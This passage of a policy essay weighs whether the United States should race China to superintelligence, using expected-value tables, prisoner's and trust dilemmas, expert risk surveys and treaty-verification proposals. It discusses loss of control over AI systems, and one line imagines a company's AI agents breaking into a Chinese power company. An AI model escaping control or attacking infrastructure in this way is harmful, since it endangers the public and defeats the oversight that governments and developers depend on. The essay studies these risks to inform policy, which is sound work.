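Allocating votes by population would give the United States a majority by itself, so its allies could never outvote it. If each country had one vote instead, a Dutch voter would count for about 19 times as much as an American voter, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Forethought therefore suggests fixed voting shares that reflect each country's size but don't grow with its population.

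The note's precedent for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%. This is encouraging because a dominant country gave up its majority, but control of communications satellites is much less to give up than control of a superintelligence.

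Votes would also give allies little control if the model weights were kept in guarded American data centers. Allies could ask for a technical veto, so that nobody could start a training run or change the system's rules without keys held in several capitals. Their best chance to get one would be before the project started, when it would still need Dutch machines and Korean memory to make its chips. Once automated factories could replace those suppliers, the allies would have much less to bargain with.

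### What everyone else would see

Most countries would be outside any such coalition. Forethought defends leaving them out partly by counting how many people a project would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people multiplies it by only about ten or twenty. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

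The first argument is a good reason to fear a dictator more than an incomplete coalition. It is unlikely to satisfy someone in Nigeria or Brazil, who would have no vote under either. Forethought recognises that excluded countries might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack the project. It wants to give them major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty.

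The difficult part is making the offer credible. The Baruch Plan asked other countries to accept inspection first and trust the United States to disarm later. Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once an American victory was clear, when other countries would have no way to punish a broken promise. An Indian government might gladly accept the medicines and cheap energy but still ask what would protect it if a later president changed his mind.

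Amodei and Aschenbrenner both point to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner regards the bargain that followed, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for such help, as the only path that has worked. But the United States did all this while it had a nuclear rival. President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, four years after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and the two superpowers negotiated the main terms of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

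The United States could make its assurances more credible by leaving other countries some means of resisting it. It could let China and Russia keep nuclear forces able to survive an attack, for example, or help India build data centers that Washington couldn't switch off. Each step would also make the American advantage less decisive, and no proposal for a national project specifies which parts of that advantage a president should be willing to give up.

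## Is a rival's victory worse than the risk of racing?

An American president who misused a decisive advantage might still do less harm than a hostile dictator would. Many supporters of a national project think this is reason enough to race, but they also have to consider the chance that nobody would control the winning system. Whether racing is worth the risk depends on how much danger it adds and how bad a rival's victory would be. On plausible estimates, racing is often better than holding back while China continues, but a slowdown by both countries is better than racing on almost any estimates.

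### The comparison in numbers

The comparison depends on two probabilities and a value. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe in which people lose control of the winning system, whoever built it, and let *w* be the chance that the United States is first. On a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0 and an American victory with an aligned system is worth 1, let *r* be the value of a rival's victory with an aligned system. *r* would be 0.5 for someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be half as good as American dominance, and negative for someone who thinks it would be worse than extinction.

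If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth 1 with probability *w* and *r* with probability 1 − *w*. The expected value is therefore

(1 − *p*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*r*).

Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and gives the United States an 80% chance of being first. If the United States holds back alone, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10%, but the country's chance of being first falls to 50%. If both countries hold back, the chance of catastrophe is also 10%, and the United States keeps its 80% chance of being first. With *r* at 0.3, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 0.688.

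| Value of a rival's victory (*r*) | Racing | Holding back alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.560 | 0.225 | 0.630 |
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.450 | 0.720 |
| 0.3 | 0.688 | 0.585 | 0.774 |
| 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.765 | 0.846 |

Racing is better than holding back unilaterally only if *r* is below about 0.66. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be three-quarters as good as an American one should therefore prefer to hold back, even though she would rather the United States won.

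A slowdown by both countries beats racing in every row, because the United States is just as likely to win and less likely to lose control. Only an *r* below −4 would reverse this. The comparison does not address whether China would agree to slow down and keep its word.

These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If racing raises the chance of catastrophe to 30% instead of 20%, and nothing else changes, racing beats holding back alone only while *r* is below 0.35. If racing raises the chance only to 15%, the limit is 0.82. Two people who agree completely about the Chinese government can therefore disagree about racing because one thinks it is slightly more dangerous than the other does.

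### A state that counts only its own survival

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government knowingly risks human extinction. The United States is about to develop superintelligence, and its government thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops. China would then either lose control of its system or dominate the United States, and the American government considers these equally bad. It goes ahead because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

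Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation, since no nation can outlive humanity. They agree, but point out that this doesn't make a state put humanity first. Extinction and conquest would both end American independence, so a government that cares only about independence will risk whichever is less likely.

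The choice can change if extinction is worse than conquest. Suppose that China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. If the United States stops, the chance of extinction is 2% and the chance of Chinese dominance is 18%. If it goes ahead, the chance of extinction is 10%. Stopping therefore lowers the risk of extinction by eight percentage points but raises the risk of Chinese dominance by 18. Going ahead is better only if Chinese dominance is at least 44% as bad as extinction.

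Many Americans would probably say that a rival's victory is worse than the risk of racing. But the government in the example assumes from the start that the two outcomes are equally bad. A senator could ask the project's supporters whether they make the same assumption.

### "Better dead than Red"

In 1959, Arthur Compton, the physicist who had directed the Manhattan Project's work on plutonium, recalled the fear that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. He told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

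That limit is extremely strict. Suppose that giving up the bomb would have raised Germany's chance of winning the war by one percentage point. Stopping at a three-in-a-million risk would then make sense only if the end of humanity were more than 3,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. This isn't absurd if you count all the people who might have lived after the Nazis eventually fell. But Compton was recalling the decision years later, after the calculations had come out the way he wanted, so his remark is weak evidence of what he would have done.

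The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" expresses the opposite judgment. Taken literally, it gives a Communist victory a negative value. Most people who accepted nuclear deterrence didn't need to hold a view this extreme, because they were accepting a risk of death rather than choosing death.

In a passage of *Superintelligence Strategy* that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the slogan and warn that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed intolerable. An official could likewise accept that risk without thinking Chinese rule was worse than death. With the other inputs unchanged, racing is better than holding back unilaterally until its risk of catastrophe reaches 32% if *r* is 0.3, or 44% if *r* is 0.

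If *r* is −1, a rival's victory is as bad as one's own is good. Holding back alone gives an even chance of each, so its expected value is zero, and racing is better at any risk short of certain catastrophe. Someone who values a rival's victory this low has no use for further evidence about safety when choosing between these two options.

### How bad would a rival's victory be?

The best argument for a low *r* is that authoritarian rule could become permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say proponents most commonly fear that an authoritarian state would dominate the world, abolish free elections and make its control of the population permanent. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but think Aschenbrenner's version of this fear was reasonable, because superintelligence would be so useful for coercion and manipulation.

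History gives some support to the fear, because much of what has ended dictatorships might not work against a state with a decisive advantage. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, but such a state would have no foreign army to fear. Its automated forces might obey orders that soldiers would refuse, and surveillance could identify organisers before they made contact with each other. Even the dictator's death might not end the regime. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died in 1975, but an AI system could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes for centuries.

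This makes a very low *r* plausible, but a negative *r* requires the much stronger assumption that people would on balance be better off dead than living under the rival. Most people in today's cruellest dictatorships try hard to stay alive, and many of them have children. A regime with superintelligence could inflict far worse suffering, so a negative value is still possible. But an official who chooses a negative value is deciding for several billion people who might prefer to live.

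There are also good reasons to set *r* higher. Regimes change, sometimes quickly. Mao's successors began dismantling his collective farms within a few years of his death in 1976, and South Korea and Taiwan both began moving from dictatorship to democracy in 1987. But none of these governments had a superintelligence to keep it in power, so these cases are more useful for estimating how long an ordinary dictatorship lasts than for ruling out a permanent one.

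The value of *r* depends heavily on how long the rival's rule would last. Suppose that a year under a victorious dictatorship is worth 0.1 and every year after it falls is worth 1. If it can never fall, *r* is 0.1. If it has a 2% chance of falling each year, it lasts 50 years on average, and *r* is about 0.43 for someone who considers only the next 50 years and about 0.96 for someone who considers the next thousand. So a person who cares about the distant future should fear a permanent dictatorship much more than a temporary one.

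An aligned system could cure diseases and make people richer even under a bad government. A dictatorship might share many of these benefits to keep its population healthy and content. The Chinese Communist Party's record gives reason for both hope and fear. Nearly 800 million people left extreme poverty in the four decades after its reforms began, but its earlier policies caused a famine around 1960 that killed tens of millions. A government that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have less reason to keep its people healthy.

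The value of *r* also depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose that a Chinese victory would be worth 0.1 to the average American, 0.8 to the average Chinese citizen and 0.6 to everyone else. Then *r* is 0.1 if only Americans count, but about 0.61 if everyone counts equally, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population. A full calculation would also have to lower the value of an American victory for people who would be worse off under it. The gap between the two victories would narrow further if American leaders abused their power at home.

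A senator may reasonably put her own voters first. But if she defends the race as good for humanity, she has to consider the interests of the roughly 1.4 billion people in China and everyone in countries on neither side. Some, but not all, of these people would fear Chinese dominance more than American dominance.

Finally, a rival that builds AGI first may not gain a decisive advantage. If a Chinese victory is equally likely to bring complete dominance, worth 0, or only a large military and economic edge, worth 0.8, then *r* is 0.4. Proponents who set *r* close to zero therefore assume both that a Chinese government would use a decisive advantage terribly and that building AGI first would give it one.

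### What experts think the risk is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%.

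*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median later doubled to 10%, but this may exaggerate the change, because people usually answer such questions in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points.

Only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the result. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents. Some sceptics also stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to join an earlier round because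 he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective.

The choice of respondents can change the answer a lot. People who came to a public event at Harvard about AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the same question, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. Wording matters too. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the even-chance date at 2098.

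Individual estimates of the risk cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The list comes partly from Wikipedia and a campaign group, so it illustrates the spread better than it represents expert opinion. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, gave a 20% chance in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei has given 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

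Several people with inside knowledge gave high estimates of the risk from AI in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

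These numbers are estimates of different risks. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, while Amodei's figure covers anything that goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Williams' figure is the closest to a value of *p* for racing, because he assumed that nobody slows down. But the comparison also needs an estimate of what would happen if the United States held back alone, and none of them gave one.

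Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. The experts also formed two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might be unable to control. Ignorance may explain some of the low estimates of existential risk. But people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to study the danger, so the better-informed group isn't necessarily right. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, International Business Times, 2026).

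People who specialise in forecasting tend to give lower numbers. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

The closest available pair of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts and experienced forecasters from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we take these as the chances of catastrophe from holding back alone and from racing, racing is better when *r* is below 0.74.

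But the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI is in 2030. In the slow one, it is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people. A country that held back on the way to AGI might reach the same abilities a few years later, so the difference between 2% and 10% probably overstates what holding back would achieve. The forecasts also include deliberate misuse but leave out a loss of control that kills few people.

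The table shows how the spread of expert opinion affects the decision. It assumes that racing doubles the risk of catastrophe, and it uses the same chances of an American victory as before.

| Chance of catastrophe if the US races | If it holds back alone | Racing is better while *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 35% | −0.32 |

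For someone as confident in AI as LeCun, almost any preference for an American victory justifies racing over holding back alone. Someone who accepts Williams' 70% should race only if a rival's victory would be clearly worse than extinction. At the survey's median of 10%, racing comes out better in the table unless the rival's victory would be nearly as good as an American one. Critics who want the United States to hold back therefore need an estimate of the risk higher than 10%, a reason to think racing multiplies it by much more than two, or a realistic chance that China would hold back too.

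### Two common mistakes

Critics of racing sometimes count loss of control only on their own side, although an escaped Chinese superintelligence would be just as dangerous to Americans as an American one. Suppose a critic sets *r* at 0.8. With the original inputs, racing is worth 0.768, while conceding to China is worth 0.8 if Chinese engineers never lose control of their system. If they have a 10% chance of losing control, conceding is worth 0.72, and racing is better.

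Officials who support a project can make the same mistake. If the American and Chinese governments each accept an independent 20% risk of losing control and both finish their projects, the chance that at least one loses control is 36%. Officials in each capital may think they have accepted only 20%. Hendrycks and his co-authors express this worry when they compare a race between several powers to "global Russian roulette".

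A proponent's argument gains only a little if China would be much more careless. Suppose that, if the United States holds back alone, a victorious China has a 30% chance of losing control, while a victorious United States still has a 10% chance. With *r* at 0.3, the value of holding back falls only from 0.585 to 0.555. The drop is small because she already thought a Chinese victory was worth little, even without a catastrophe.

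Proponents more often mistakenly treat the risk of catastrophe as fixed. If *p* is 10% whether or not the United States races, then racing is better than holding back unilaterally for anyone who even slightly prefers an American victory. The argument seems to need no judgment about safety because proponents have already assumed that racing does not increase the risk.

Racing probably raises the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of AI progress, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also much less useful if nobody is willing to stop because of them.

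Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four dangers besides loss of control that alignment alone wouldn't remove, including preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what they are told. If racing also brought a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing control, the value of *r* below which racing is better than unilateral restraint would fall from 0.66 to 0.53.

The best defence of treating the risk as fixed is that China will race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist whatever the United States did, and joining in would add little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because Chinese leaders would have a reason to race if the United States did, and American restraint would make them less likely to. With the original inputs and *r*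 at 0.3, holding back is better than racing if it has at least a 55% chance of leading China to hold back too.

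## Are racing and losing the only options?

Supporters of a national project usually compare racing with letting China win, as Commissioner Kuiken did. On the last section's numbers, racing beats holding back alone, but holding back together with China beats both. Katzke and Futerman report that some advocates accept the downsides of a race but still want the United States to win one, because they think cooperation is extremely unlikely. The case for a project therefore depends partly on whether an agreement could last. An imperfect agreement could still be better than racing, but it would need good inspections, and Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only to talk.

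### Two ways to describe the race

The table shows the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Because racing pays better whatever the other country does, both would break an agreement unless something made cheating costly.

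Katzke and Futerman put a trust dilemma in its place. The table follows their description, in which a country that races alone gets 2.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States still does best by racing too. But if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Joint restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, because in either case neither country gains by changing course alone.

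The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ over whether winning against a rival that holds back is better than joint restraint. Advocates expect the winner to dominate safely, while Katzke and Futerman expect a high risk of war, loss of control or a coup at home. On the last section's scale, a country certain to win gets 1 minus the risk of catastrophe, and joint restraint is worth 0.774 to the United States, so racing alone is better only if the risk is below about 23%. An official who puts the risk at 20% is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 30% is in a trust dilemma.

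Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, by changing the advocates' payoffs. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. These changes only make racing alone equal to joint restraint, which is also worth 3. They then raise joint restraint to 5 because of the benefits of cooperation. If an advocate expects little from cooperation and rejects this last change, the argument shows only that racing is no longer clearly better.

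In a trust dilemma, each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. Let *q* be the chance that China holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But the 10 is only an illustration. If joint restraint were worth 3, *q* would have to be above 50%.

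### How much cheating an agreement could survive

The last section's values allow a more careful estimate. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.3, racing is worth 0.688, holding back alone 0.585 and holding back together 0.774. When China secretly breaks an agreement, the United States is holding back alone. If the chance of this is *c*, the agreement is worth

0.774(1 − *c*) + 0.585*c* = 0.774 − 0.189*c*.

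This is better than racing as long as *c* is below 0.086 ÷ 0.189, or about 46%. The calculation assumes that inspectors who catch China cheating do so early enough to restore the agreement. The limit is lower for someone who fears a Chinese victory more.

| Value of a Chinese victory | Highest acceptable chance of undetected cheating |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17% |
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.7 | No limit, because holding back alone already beats racing |

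These limits show when the United States should sign, but not whether China would comply. Suppose Chinese leaders value their own victory at 1 and an American victory at 0.3. An agreement that preserves America's 80% chance of being first is worth 0.396 to them. If they cheat undetected, they have an even chance of being first, which is worth 0.585. If inspectors catch them and both countries race, they get 0.352. They would therefore gain by cheating unless inspectors had at least an 81% chance of catching them.

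So an agreement can be worth the risk for the leading country and still tempt the country that is behind to cheat. A credible American promise to share the benefits would reduce that temptation. If it raised the value of an American victory to 0.5 for Chinese leaders, a 69% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

### What inspectors could see

A limit on the size of training runs would be the easiest rule to check. For example, the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would require permission for any run above 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, a run of that size would need about 290,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 400 megawatts. Satellites could spot the construction of data centers that large, and inspectors could check electricity use and chip purchases.

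Hiding such a run would become easier each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, the same result would take about 32,000 chips after two years and 3,600 after four, few enough to fit in an ordinary data center. Rendall and colleagues expect developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Negotiators could lower the limit over time, but inspectors would then have to watch many more buildings. A cheat could also split a run among several sites.

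It would be harder to tell what a known data center was doing. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology isn't integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work and think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That looks doubtful in 2026, because companies train their largest models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, and a commercial model may also be a step towards superintelligence.

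Inspectors could examine the training code, but they might learn algorithmic secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite Vaynman's work with Andrew Coe on this problem. States often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal enough to threaten their security. Chinese inspectors would need the same access to OpenAI and Google that American inspectors had in China.

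Cold War arms control had both successes and failures. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. But the Soviet Union had also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which did not require routine inspections, and it secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years afterwards. Data centers are about as easy to count as missiles, but the work inside them is more like biology, where equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons.

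Katzke and Futerman would add outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and chips that report how their owners use them. These measures could reveal cheating that satellites miss, though whistleblowing would be much riskier in China than in California.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China would be easier to hold to an agreement if it weren't racing to build superintelligence. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found no support for it in Chinese public rhetoric or in public evidence about investment. Rendall and colleagues also cite an April 2025 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk for their view that China isn't obviously acting as if it's in a race.

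The public evidence still favours Ó hÉigeartaigh, despite some signs to the contrary. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's goal was artificial superintelligence, and NBC News reported the following month that China was starting to talk about it. Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had copied its models also suggests that those companies badly want to catch up. But a company's ambition isn't government policy, and none of this shows that the state is directing a race. Public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, however.

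A government that doubts superintelligence is coming has little reason to cheat on an agreement, but it also has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centers. If China later became convinced, it might take an agreement more seriously but also be more tempted to break it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), so the American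 name doesn't show that the talks are about systems far more capable than people.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, relaying The Hindu, adds that Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders had a summit on 18 and 19 November.

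None of these announcements limits training or lets in inspectors. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel relies on each government to report honestly, so it can't verify a slowdown. Exchanging lists of large data centers would be a much stronger sign that a slowdown was possible.

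### A project with several owners

The Forethought proposal, by the philosopher William MacAskill, would replace an American project with a multilateral one. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. All the founders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers.

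This plan requires the United States to accept partners who could stop it from using AGI as it liked. MacAskill thinks it might accept them to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. MacAskill is more hesitant about the plan than he once was, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment.

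The project would also need a monopoly on frontier training to gain time for safety. China could buy a minority share but might see little difference between this project and an American one with allies. If China refused to join and ignored the training limit, the race would continue.

### A verified slowdown

Other proposals would slow everyone down. Rendall and colleagues list several that call for international limits or a moratorium, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Barnett and Scher describe how governments could prepare for a moratorium by first building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to monitor frontier AI and jointly stop it. Governments could do this while still disagreeing about whether a halt was necessary.

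Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under a halt. Under a national project, they rate only the risk of misuse as low. They favour a halt but acknowledge that it would be difficult to put in place, would delay the benefits of AI and might last for decades.

A slowdown depends on verification and on both governments becoming worried before it is too late. It would probably also require an American law binding AI companies, because a president's promise to hold back would mean little to China if OpenAI kept developing AGI.

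### Private development with preparation for pacing

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a more modest plan that leaves development to private companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to be able to slow development, though they aren't sure that doing so would do more good than harm. The government would define in advance when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or wider use of existing AI.

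Officials would need to know what is happening inside the companies. Fist and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. A government can therefore value a lead without starting a national project.

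This approach assumes that there will be some warning of danger and that officials will act on it. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a company could pass the threshold before Congress agreed on what to do. The preparations would be useful even if that never happened, because better reporting would also help the government deal with ordinary accidents.

### When one side can win outright

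Aschenbrenner expects agreements to fail because breaking them would be too easy and too rewarding. He argues that the superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by a few hundred would have made little difference. By contrast, a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might gain a decisive advantage. Even if neither government wanted to cheat, each might do so for fear that the other would.

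Katzke and Futerman reply that rational leaders wouldn't want to win this way, because a superintelligence would endanger its owner too. That danger would deter a leader who took loss of control seriously, but not one who trusted the engineers and expected to control the system.

An agreement would therefore have to stop both countries well short of a decisive advantage, so that a country that cheated would need longer to win than inspectors would need to catch it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed this principle by keeping Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018, so even good verification can't preserve an agreement if the stronger party wants to leave.

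If inspectors need six months to find a hidden project, the other country has time to respond under a limit that leaves two years of work before a decisive advantage, but not under one that leaves three months. As AI speeds up AI research, that work will take less time and Aschenbrenner's objection will become stronger, which is a reason to negotiate early.
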